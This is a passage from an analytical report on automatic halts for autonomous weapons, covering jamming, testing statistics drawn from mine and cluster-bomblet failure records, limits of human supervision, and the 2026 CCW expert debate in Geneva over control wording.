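On these invented figures, the compromise recovers more than half of the lost weapons for less than a quarter of the extra wrongful strikes. The remaining 30 weapons have no approved target, and they cause most of the trouble at an error rate of 5 percent or more. (To reach the average of 5 percent with the other 40 at 2 percent, they would have to be wrong 9 percent of the time.)

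The average of 3.5 wrongful strikes per battle can also be misleading. If the errors share a cause, nine battles out of ten might pass without any, while in the tenth something fools half of the jammed weapons and causes 35 wrongful strikes. The average is still 3.5, but the first nine battles would give a commander no warning of the tenth.

Anyone who prefers carrying on to halting is also making a judgement about value. The 70 jammed weapons make 66.5 correct strikes and 3.5 wrongful ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. Even if every correct strike achieves something, carrying on is better than halting only if one wrongful strike does less harm than 19 correct strikes do good. That may be true if the wrongful strike hits an empty field and the correct ones stop an assault, but it is hard to believe if the wrongful strike hits a full bus. The ratio is also no defence under the law of war if the commander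 neglected a feasible precaution.

How much an army loses when jammed weapons halt depends partly on the price of each weapon. To keep 100 in action while the enemy jams 70 percent, the army would have to release about 333. At $1,000 each, the extra 233 would cost $233,000, which many armies could afford. At $1 million each, they would cost $233 million, and the pressure to let jammed weapons keep operating would be far greater. Extra weapons don't help if the enemy can jam the whole area.

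Enemies also have good reason to jam weapons that have no automatic halt. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the company's own Ghost reconnaissance drone also struggled. A spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first, and that a later model had addressed them. Jamming was worthwhile because those drones needed their signals to work. A halt adds to the enemy's incentive to jam only if the army would otherwise have sent a weapon that could do its job without signals.

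An enemy can also gain from interfering with a weapon that doesn't halt, because it may be able to turn a weapon flying on a false position into a diplomatic incident. The May explosion in Latvia led the defence minister to resign, and the prime minister resigned after her coalition collapsed. In *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, a foreign ministry spokesman says that Moscow diverts the drones deliberately. President Zelensky warned in June that Russia might exploit such incidents to weaken support for Kyiv (Osmanqizi, 2026, *Zelensky Warns Russia May Use 'Stray' Drone Strategy to Divide Europe*).

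No one has proven that Russia deliberately diverted the drones. *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes the incursions mainly as a side effect of Russia's efforts to defend itself. But Russia could benefit from the incursions without having planned them, and a halt that reliably brought drones down before the border would remove that benefit.

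A designer can make jamming less useful to the enemy without removing the halt. If the weapon pauses and resumes when contact returns, the enemy has to keep jamming for as long as it wants the weapon out of action, and a jammer that transmits continuously is easier to find and attack. A separate stop channel that still works when the video link fails also reduces the number of weapons that need to halt.

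As with expiring permissions, the objection is stronger for a ship under missile attack than for a drone searching near a town, so a military would do better to set halt rules for each mission than to use one rule for all its weapons.

### Pressure to switch halts off

A commander who has just lost 70 weapons out of 100 to a safety rule will want to turn it off. That may be reasonable if most of the halts were false. Safety engineers have long known that people disable alarms that go off too often. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a technician told investigators that the general alarm had not been set to sound automatically because managers didn't want false alarms waking people at night. Disabling a weapon's automatic halts would prevent necessary halts as well as false ones. The army would see the benefit at once but the harm much later, if at all.

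It is probably safer for a manufacturer to provide a few tested settings, including the compromise of finishing approved attacks, than to provide no way to turn the halt off. Soldiers in a long war modify their equipment, and an improvised bypass may disable more than they intended. A fixed halt may also be wrong for some missions, such as the defence of that ship. With tested settings, a commander who needs more from the weapon doesn't have to remove every limit to get it.

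Changing the setting should take more effort than sending one message, as the accident in Channel Islands Harbor shows. An army could require two people and a physical key, record who made the change and why, and make the weapon revert to the stricter setting after each mission. For single-use drones, the last measure means every drone leaves the factory with its halts on. The legal review should cover each setting separately, since approval may depend on the halt.

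These controls also slow down legitimate changes. A unit whose weapons keep halting during an assault can't wait a week for headquarters to answer. The decision should therefore come before the mission, when the commander has time to consider the expected jamming and who lives in the area. If a unit keeps asking for an exception, the army should examine the unit's false halts and adjust the rule, since a halt doesn't protect anyone if soldiers work around it.

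### Captured weapons

The enemy may capture a halted weapon. If each of the 70 jammed weapons has a 5 percent chance of being captured intact, the chance that at least one is captured intact is about 97 percent. An army that uses halts on this scale should assume that the enemy will soon have one to study.

When an enemy captures a cheap drone, the information stored in it may matter much more than the loss of the drone. It could reveal the target list, the boundaries of the permitted area and the conditions that trigger a halt, and it might include codes that other weapons accept. If every weapon carries the same codes, one capture endangers them all. Giving each weapon its own short-lived codes limits the damage to that weapon. The halt should also remain safe when the enemy knows how it works, because replacing its rules across thousands of weapons will be much harder than replacing a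 code.

Other people also recover weapons that carry on without halting. Three armed drones came down in Finland without exploding, and Just Security lists forced landings in enemy territory among the effects of spoofing. The fair comparison is therefore between how many intact weapons an army loses with halts and how many it loses without them. It probably loses more with halts, particularly if the weapons land gently. It loses fewer if the weapons return home, which requires fuel and a position fix.

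A weapon can erase its codes and target list when it halts, which is less dangerous to people nearby than blowing itself up. But erasing everything would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In Estonia, officials have examined surviving drone parts for signs that Ukraine's account of the incursions was false and have found none. A designer can avoid this loss of evidence by deleting the codes and targets but keeping an encrypted log that only the owner can read. If the weapon comes down in a neutral country, the owner would have to share that log before investigators could establish whether the halt had worked.

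## How reliable a halt must be, and how to show it

Sea mines have had automatic halts for more than a century. Self-destructing land mines and artillery bomblets came later, and the people who cleared them after wars have recorded how many failed. Most of these halts are timers, so these records show how well a promised failure rate holds up in the field for nearly the simplest kind of halt.

### The 1907 rules for sea mines and torpedoes

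The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". In a current of 1 metre a second, such a mine could drift 3.6 kilometres in that hour. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so when it misses. Unlike the rule on unanchored mines, these two rules depend on what happens to the weapon rather than on a person losing control of it.

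The convention is more lenient about anchored mines that stay in place. States must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time" and, if they stop watching them, must warn shipping as soon as military needs permit. The convention sets no maximum failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether a mechanism that fails one time in ten complies.

The treaty also applies only if every state fighting the war is a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. The treaty doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or sound instead of to contact. CAPTOR isn't a contact mine either, but the torpedo it releases seems to fall under the torpedo rule.

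### Two layers in the 1996 land-mine rules

Amended Protocol II to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which states adopted in 1996, sets numerical reliability requirements for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

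If the self-destruct only just meets its limit, the backup may fail in 1 percent of the mines that are left:

10% × 1% = 0.1%, or one in 1,000

The treaty doesn't state the 1 percent figure. A self-destruct mechanism that fails 1 percent of the time, paired with a backup that fails 10 percent of the time, would also comply. If 10,000 mines only just met the treaty's limits, 1,000 could still be working after 30 days and 10 after 120 days.

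A common-cause failure would invalidate this result. If the damage that stopped the self-destruct also disables the backup in 5 percent of the mines that fail to self-destruct, about six in every 1,000 mines will still work. Battery exhaustion is a good backup because it doesn't depend on a mechanism operating.

The wording leaves some gaps. The limits apply to how a state designs and builds its mines, but the protocol prescribes no test. The word "activated" seems to exclude mines that never armed. A mine that no longer works as a mine also still contains explosive.

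The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, except that an army may use mines without these mechanisms inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, provided it clears the mines before leaving. A hand-laid mine therefore generally needs either an automatic halt or people monitoring it.

Article 6(3) requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, plus a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no reliability figures. These mines have the weakest rule, although they are the closest in purpose to a drone that attacks lorries.

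States haven't agreed on a numerical threshold for autonomous weapons either, so for now each has to choose its own. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate told the CCW experts that the control measures in their draft text "don't prescribe specific thresholds", for instance on area or duration.

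### Promised and observed failure rates

Two investigations compared how well self-destruct mechanisms worked with what their makers or users had promised. *Military Operations* (2002), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined American scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied an Israeli artillery bomblet used in Lebanon in 2006. Each shell releases 49 bomblets, which should explode on impact. If one doesn't, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later.

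| | Scatterable mines, Kuwait 1991 | M85 bomblets, Lebanon 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised failure rate | 0.01% | Under 1% |
| Result in tests | No live mines left from almost 67,000 | 1.11% of 9,408 bomblets failed |
| Result in the field | At least 1.7%, on a contractor's count | About 10% at three sites |
| Who counted | A company clearing one of seven sectors | A clearance team from Norwegian People's Aid |

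### The dispute over Kuwait

American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, with timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the promised rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Conventional Munitions Systems, a clearance contractor in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977 in its sector alone. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, so the company had no financial reason to inflate the count. About 150 of its staff were retired US military bomb-disposal experts.

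The Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies, and suspected that CMS had misidentified some of the ordnance. One figure does look wrong, because CMS reported 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces said they had fired only 432. But excluding all the RAAM mines still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. GAO noted that the Pentagon offered no alternative data, and that a Pentagon official who visited the clearance operation had considered its records thorough and accurate.

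American forces may also have used more mines than they reported, but that can't explain the gap. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, they would have had to use almost 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds. The United States had about 19 million mines of all kinds worldwide, and took 2.2 million to the war.

A better explanation may be that the promised rate was roughly right for mines that armed, but CMS also counted mines that never did. Most of the mines were Gators, which aircraft drop in clusters. In tests, about 3 percent of the anti-tank Gators and 5 percent of the anti-personnel ones that survived landing failed to arm. A mine that never arms may never start its self-destruct timer. Failures at those rates would leave thousands of duds, more than enough to account for the 1,046 Gators that CMS found. But CMS staff believed they had seen Gators explode by themselves more than a year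 after the war, which suggests that some had armed.

For Volcano, another American mine system, a manufacturer could quote two very different failure rates, depending on how it defines failure. In one test, 66 of 564 mines (12 percent) failed in some way, but the testers classed only one (0.2 percent) as a hazardous dud.

A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many officers had said privately they would never use scatterable mines where their own troops operated. The US services attributed none of their Gulf War casualties to American mines, but nobody identified the mines involved in 46 of the 81 mine casualties.

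### Counting the bomblets in Lebanon

Israel hadn't released its firing records, so King and colleagues had to estimate how many bomblets had landed. The clearance team counted empty shell casings and base parts at each site and multiplied the number of shells by 49. It searched for duds on the surface and down to 20 centimetres, and included duds that others had already removed from known positions. At the three sites with enough evidence, the team counted 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets.

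Human Rights Watch reported that clearance teams had removed 6,892 M85s by January 2008. That total can't give a failure rate for M85s with a self-destruct device, because the teams used the same name for a version without one.

The three sites aren't a random sample. Clearance teams learned of sites because somebody had found duds there, so they would not have heard about a shell whose bomblets all exploded. This could exaggerate the average, but it is very unlikely to explain the results. At one site, a single shell left six duds. If each bomblet independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more.

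King and colleagues also left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Including them would have doubled the rate at that site to 25 percent. The study had a political purpose, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was promoting a ban on cluster munitions. But King and colleagues published their counts for each site, which few manufacturers do.

The Norwegian army's 2006 trial helps explain the difference between tests and war. The army fired 9,408 bomblets onto hard gravel, where nearly all exploded on impact. Only 35 armed and then failed to explode on impact, so the trial tested the self-destruct device in just those cases. The device worked in 26 of them and failed in nine, a failure rate of 26 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 43 percent.

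That weakness would matter much more on soft ground. If 20 percent of bomblets armed but didn't explode on landing, a self-destruct device that failed 26 percent of the time would leave about 5 percent of the bomblets as duds, not counting those that never armed. The other 95 duds in the trial hadn't armed, so their self-destruct devices couldn't work. The device also used the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a bad detonator disabled both.

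Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study after Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions. Its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) argues that no newer design changes the main findings, and rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat. The organisation campaigns against these weapons and the notice gives no new field measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the original counts.

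### How far the comparison carries

A mobile weapon that fails to halt can run out of power much sooner than a mine. A scattered mine whose self-destruct fails may stay dangerous until its battery dies months later. If a drone's 20-minute timer fails and its battery lasts 50 minutes, it can search for only another half an hour. In that time, however, it can travel 90 kilometres at 50 metres a second. A robot parked at a crossroads or a weapon lying on the seabed is much more like a mine.

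Mines and bomblets fail one at a time, from a bent pin or a bad detonator, but a mistake in a drone's software is in every copy, so 1,000 drones might all fail to halt at the same deadline. However, a drone can test its own clock and sensors before launch, and its crew can fix or reject it if something is wrong.

The comparison with mines and bomblets is weakest for abort conditions. A timer has to do the same thing every time, but software that looks for a bus has to recognize it in a different scene on every mission, and its failure rate in daylight may be a poor guide to its failure rate at dusk. The record of mines and bomblets therefore shows how much more often a device can fail in war than in tests, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a searching drone.

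### Choosing a target

How reliable a halt has to be depends on how often a weapon will need it. With *N* releases, a chance *q* that a release will need the halt, and a chance *m* that the halt fails when needed:

expected missed halts = *N* × *q* × *m*

Suppose an army releases 1,000 searching drones. Of these, 400 find no target and must stop at their deadline, and 20 must abort an attack because a bus or something similar appears. If the timer fails 10 percent of the time, as the mine rules allow for self-destruction, 40 drones will search past their deadline. To keep the expected number to one, the timer can fail at most 0.25 percent of the time. The abort condition could fail 5 percent of the time and still cause only one expected missed halt, because the drones need it much less often.

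One missed abort may do much more harm than one late timer, so the army shouldn't necessarily accept the same number of each. Meeting a reliability target also doesn't replace the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

### What a number of trials can prove

Suppose a halt fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995. A tester who sees 2,995 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives about the number of tests needed at this confidence level, provided none fail.

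The table shows how many trials a tester needs for 95 percent confidence. The lower two rows come from King and colleagues, and the top row uses the same method.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures seen | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A halt that only slightly beats the standard will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A manufacturer who wants to pass needs a much better halt than the standard requires, or a longer test that allows some failures.

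The tester should choose the length of the trial in advance. Extending the trial from 2,995 to 4,742 after a failure gives a halt with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 a second chance to pass. This raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to nearly 8, and further extensions raise it again.

Only trials in which the weapon needed to halt count towards these totals. The Norwegian army dropped 9,408 bomblets, but only 35 of them tested the self-destruct device. Similarly, 3,000 drone flights in which no bus appeared would not test whether the drone aborts for buses.

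The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a halt always works by day but fails 30 percent of the time at dusk, and a tenth of missions take place at dusk and the rest by day. It will fail in 3 percent of missions, but 3,000 daytime trials would show no failures. Repeating one scene 3,000 times is no better, because the software may produce the same output every time.

Testing two layers separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. A tester needs 29 trials to show that one layer fails less than 10 percent of the time and 299 to show that the other fails less than 1 percent. The tester also needs trials of the whole weapon to look for faults that defeat both layers.

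### Jamming trials, simulation and deliberate faults

Few armies can afford 3,000 realistic flights for every halt, so testers have to combine several methods.

**Trials under jamming** should include both gradual and sudden loss of the link. Across the trials, the link should fail before the search, during it, just after lock-on and while an order is arriving. In some trials, testers should also interfere with satellite navigation. They can do much of this in a shielded room or on a closed range, where the interference won't affect aircraft or phones. They should use inert warheads and count false halts as well as missed ones, since a drone that never attacks would have no missed halts.

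Simulation can run thousands of missions overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, but the simulated world may be wrong, like the simulated rain in the tests of software that finds people from the air. A developer should therefore use the simulation to predict the result of a real trial, then run the trial and compare the two. If they disagree, running more missions in the same simulation won't help.

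The scenarios should come from someone other than the developer, who will tend to think of situations the weapon can already handle. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists workshops in August and September 2026 at which UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave delegates realistic scenarios for the use of autonomous weapons in wars between states and in civil wars. They were meant for discussing the law, but a tester could turn them into trials by adding a detail such as a ceasefire or a bus.

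**Fault injection** means causing a fault on purpose to see how the weapon responds. A tester can freeze the camera image, stop the clock, restart the computer during an attack or feed the weapon a false position. Fault injection is the most efficient way to test a backup, because every trial uses the backup. If the Norwegian army had disabled the impact fuzes on 300 bomblets while still letting the bomblets arm, it would have tested the self-destruct device up to 300 times instead of 35.

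Fault injection shows how a weapon responds to a fault but not how often the fault will occur, and it covers only the faults somebody thought of. The capsizing of the US Navy's towboat is a good reason to test halts and safety locks while crews tow, load, repair and recover the weapon, as well as during attacks.

### Testing again after a software update

An update can make earlier trials irrelevant. Under US policy, the Pentagon's testing director decides whether a changed system needs retesting, and the right answer depends on what has changed. Most of the old evidence still applies after a developer corrects a map label, but retraining the software that recognises vehicles may change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for the update.

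Developers can rarely repeat every test after each update. A developer who issued an update every two weeks and ran 2,995 trials each time would need about 78,000 trials a year. More realistically, the developer could rerun the full set of simulations after every update, along with every scenario that has ever caused a failure, and then fly fewer real trials. The developer should keep some scenarios out of training, or the software may learn to pass the test without getting better at anything else.

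Keeping the halt separate from the targeting software reduces the need for retesting. If a timer has its own processor and power supply, and an update doesn't affect its connection to the weapon, the earlier trials of the timer are still good evidence. An abort condition that shares a camera and image software with the targeting system needs new trials whenever either changes.

Hardware changes too, because batteries and explosives age in storage. The US Army regularly tests samples from its ammunition stocks. According to GAO, it suspended use of one lot of artillery-delivered mines that failed and of another munition that didn't self-destruct on time. An army that buys drones by the hundred thousand could do the same with each production batch.

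### The records a reviewer should demand

A reviewer who receives only a failure rate can't judge it. Britain's defence ministry once combined a 2.3 percent result for the M85 from a trial in Norway with a 0.74 percent result from acceptance tests, and reported 1.9 percent. Norway's average of 1.11 percent included a rate of 1.47 percent for shells fired with the larger propellant charge, and a commander who needs the longer range should know that higher rate.

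| Record | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The definition of failure, written before the trials | Whether the developer reclassified awkward results afterwards |
| How many times the weapon needed each halt | Whether 3,000 flights tested the halt 3,000 times or 35 |
| Results for each condition, including the worst | Whether an average hides failures at dusk or under jamming |
| Every excluded trial, with the reason | Whether the exclusions would also happen in war |
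| Software version, settings and production batch | Whether the army is releasing the weapon that the developer tested |
| Faults injected and how the weapon responded | Which failures nobody has tried |
| Failures in service | Whether the test results still hold |

Failure must be defined carefully. Some manufacturers count only armed duds, which they call hazardous, as failures. By that measure, nine of the 9,408 bomblets in the Norwegian trial failed, or about 0.1 percent. But when researchers put the unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, about 19 percent exploded. For a drone, the reviewer should ask whether "halted" means it has stopped attacking, has landed, or is safe to pick up.

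Records from service are the hardest to get. GAO cites an army report that the US Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions in the Gulf War without reporting or recording them, and that American units later found themselves moving through those minefields. Amended Protocol II requires armies to record where and when they scatter mines, how many they scatter, and the self-destruct time. An army could keep similar records for every autonomous weapon it releases to operate without communications, and also record whether the weapon came back and, if it didn't, what investigators found.

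The best time for the army to demand all this is before it signs the contract, because a supplier has less reason to hand over its data once it has been paid. If the records cover only some conditions, the reviewer can approve the weapon only for those. For example, 3,000 successful halts over open fields in daylight would justify approving a drone only for those conditions.

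## Whether automatic halts can replace a person who can intervene

A reviewer can learn from test records how often a halt works. The reviewer still has to decide whether a working halt would do what a person with a live override does: learn of a change, judge what it means, get a stop order to the weapon and confirm that the attack has ended.

| Mechanism | Learn of a change | Judge what it means | Stop the weapon | Confirm the stop |
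|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-link response | Only that contact has gone | No | Yes, if the response includes ending attacks | No |
| Expiring permission | A person can, until the last renewal | A person can, until the last renewal | Yes, once it lapses | The operator knows the latest possible time |
| Limits on place, time and strikes | Only the weapon's own position, clock and count | No | Yes | A deadline gives the latest possible time |
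| Abort condition | Only what the sensors can detect | Only by a rule somebody wrote beforehand | Yes, until it is too late to turn away | No |
| Defensive hold | Only signs of an attack | Only whether something looks like a threat | It starts no attacks but may still fire | No |
| Self-destruct or self-deactivation | No | No | Yes, usually for good | A fixed timer gives the expected time |

An automatic halt can stop a weapon later in an attack than a person can, as the timing of the drone's run at the lorry showed.

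Automatic halts send no message, but they can also provide some assurance that a weapon has stopped, which an unanswered stop order can't. Suppose a drone has to stop attacking after 20 minutes, its timer fails 0.25 percent of the time, and its battery lasts 50 minutes. A commander can tell an ambulance crew that the risk of the drone still searching at minute 21 is at most one in 400, and that it can't still be flying by minute 51.

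Learning and judging are much harder to replace, because an abort condition covers only events that somebody foresaw and that a sensor can detect.

### How well people supervise weapons

Comparisons between automatic halts and human supervisors should use the actual performance of both, and supervisors get bored, distracted and overloaded. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

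Reliable machines can make this worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it varied. A supervisor may therefore stop checking a drone that nearly always picks the right target.

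A person's ability to intervene also depends on how many weapons they supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) simulated the job of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16. One person supervising 20 searching drones may have an override but be unable to use it effectively.

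In war, supervisors have failed at different parts of the job. On 12 April 1999, a NATO crew member was steering a bomb by video towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came onto the bridge. The bomb hit the train and killed at least ten people. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the crew member had less than a second to react. A critic who studied the video thought there was more time, but a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia concluded that even on that view the crew member probably had less than seven or eight seconds. In the lorry example, the override took 12 seconds, but the drone needed only 3 of them to swing clear. If the critic was right, an on-board rule might have had time to act when a person did not.

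More time doesn't guarantee better judgement. In February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for more than three hours before helicopters attacked them and killed at least 15 civilians. A US military inquiry criticised the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, which had played down signs that children were present.

News of a mistake can also travel too slowly to stop an attack. An American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. According to General John Campbell, the US commander there, the attack began at 2:08 in the morning and the charity's telephone warning reached an American officer at 2:20. Headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, by which time the gunship had stopped firing. A permission that expired after ten minutes would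 have lapsed at 2:18, but a commander who believed the target was correct would probably have renewed it.

These cases show how supervisors fail but not how often, because disasters lead to inquiries, while there is little record when somebody steers a missile into an empty field. American crews have a term for doing that, "shift cold", which suggests that it isn't rare. People can also handle situations that nobody planned for, as the operator of the robot near Lyman did when three soldiers surrendered to it.

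Suppose that a weapon's sensors can detect 60 percent of the events that should stop an attack, and that its automatic halts catch 80 percent of those. Suppose also that a person with a working link stops the attack in time for 75 percent of all such events, whether or not the sensors can detect them. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of events that lead to a stop, assuming that the person and the halts fail independently.

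| Share of the time that the link works | Person alone | Halts alone | Person and halts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 48% | 87% |
| 60% | 45% | 48% | 71% |
| 0% | 0% | 48% | 48% |

On these invented figures, halts alone do better than a person alone when the link works less than 64 percent of the time. But halts never stop an attack in response to the 40 percent of events that the sensors can't detect, such as a new ceasefire. Having both would help less at dusk, because darkness may hide a bus from both the software and the person watching the video.

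### Advance control directives and their critics

A person might be able to judge a weapon's actions in advance when nobody can judge events as they happen. S. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of military technology, develops this idea in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to say. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise a weapon's future actions after the slow deliberation that moral and legal responsibility requires.

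Devitt is considering operations too fast for a person to follow and others too slow for anyone to stay alert. Mackworth's results support her point about the slow ones. A person who spends an hour planning while fresh may make better decisions than one who has been watching a screen for hours.

A directive might limit the lorry drone to one road, a 20-minute search and a single strike, and require it to abort if any large object appears beside the target. These are all automatic halts, but under the directive a named commander chooses them for this mission and has to justify them, which is better than leaving the choice to whoever set the defaults at the factory.

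In *Enough* (2004), however, Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills, a common kind of advance directive, have failed. People find it hard to predict what they would want in an illness they have never had, and their written instructions often don't fit the case that arises. Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a power of attorney, which names somebody to make the decision at the time. That remedy isn't available for a weapon without a communications link, because nobody is there to decide.

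The analogy is also weak because patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it. And a doctor can see when an instruction makes no sense in the circumstances, but a drone will follow it anyway.

Peter Asaro's *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) predates Devitt's proposal but implies a more basic objection to it. Asaro argues that a person must consider each decision to kill, much as a court must hear each case. A defender of directives could answer that a directive covering one road for 20 minutes addresses a fairly specific case. That answer is much less convincing when the directive covers a whole province for a week, so Devitt's proposal works best when the directive is narrow and expires soon.

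### The debate in Geneva on 1 September 2026

The CCW experts argued about a similar question in the last week of their three-year mandate. Ireland had proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the afternoon session garbles some words but clearly shows disagreement over that phrase.

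Singapore read the phrase as a demand for constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice. It gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds. This argument holds for a gun like the Phalanx, but not for a drone that searches for two hours, because the drone's supervisor would have plenty of time to intervene.

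Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. It also argued that the law doesn't require a human determination for each use. Israel wanted the draft's control measures, which include limits on duration and area and a means of deactivation, to be examples that states could use "where appropriate".

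Finland's delegate made the best case for automatic halts, arguing that every weapon has a point after which people can't call off an attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort at any point in the operation. This is nearly right about timing, although a drone 50 metres from a lorry can't turn away even if its software triggers an abort. The argument is weaker on detection, because the weapon's sensors must first pick up a reason to abort, and at night they may not.

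Norway objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a determination made before activation as sufficient. It said the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Its delegate said this did not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at a particular moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

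Pakistan raised a related concern about the draft's words "provided they determine", warning that the determination could become "a substitute for the control rather than the reason for it". A commander could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. This distinction is also a good objection to advance control directives, because even a carefully written directive doesn't enable the weapon to respond to something the directive leaves out.

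Sri Lanka took the strictest position. It said that allowing "indirect" control would create a loophole that could reduce human control to programming before the mission, and that timely deactivation requires real-time control. It also acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise. Taken literally, its position would rule out any weapon that searches for targets without a communications link, however good its automatic halts are.

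The ICRC's position was less strict than Sri Lanka's. Its delegate said that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in a specific attack. A weapon out of contact could meet that test if it operated in a small area for a short time. But the ICRC regarded all of the draft's control measures as minimum requirements, and wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements.

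The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. A person with a communications link might hear about the change, but if the weapon had no link, its sensors would only detect the same bus. The ICRC's proposal would therefore rule out buses as targets altogether.

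The United States and China both accepted automatic halts but wanted to soften the requirement for them. China's delegate noted that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically after losing their connection. China proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and it had concerns about listing limits on scale, duration and area. China also called human control a core element of the text, which is hard to reconcile with letting each developer decide whether a halt is needed.

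The American delegation objected to the word "timely" because the law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, basing them on Amended Protocol II's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines. Under that wording, a bus parked beside a targeted lorry wouldn't trigger deactivation, because destroying the lorry would still serve the military purpose.

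A separate American proposal would fill part of that gap by covering measures, again where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. An abort condition could count as such a measure, since the proposal doesn't specify that a person must cancel the engagement. How much the proposal would require depends on when a reviewer judges feasibility. Intervention is impossible once jamming has cut the link, but a developer could have added a stop channel during design.

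Norway's test seems the most useful for judging a halt. A halt can carry out a judgement that somebody made before release, but not one made later. A weapon out of contact therefore passes the test only for as long as a new judgement is unlikely to be needed, which may be half an hour over empty sea or a few minutes beside a village.

### What "and/or" decides

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft as of 18 December 2025, was more explicit about halts. It called on states to ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon would need both features if the text said only "and", but either one would be enough if it said only "or".

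| Weapon | If the text means "and" | If the text means "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop channel and timer | Complies | Complies |
| Timer but no link | Fails | Complies |
| Link but no timer or other halt | Fails | Complies |

A state that wants to field a weapon without a communications link needs the "or" reading, under which the timer replaces the person. "And/or" lets each state choose, so in practice it requires no more than "or" does. As the last row shows, the same wording would also allow a weapon that people can switch off by radio but that has no automatic halt. If the radio link were jammed, there could be no way to stop that weapon.

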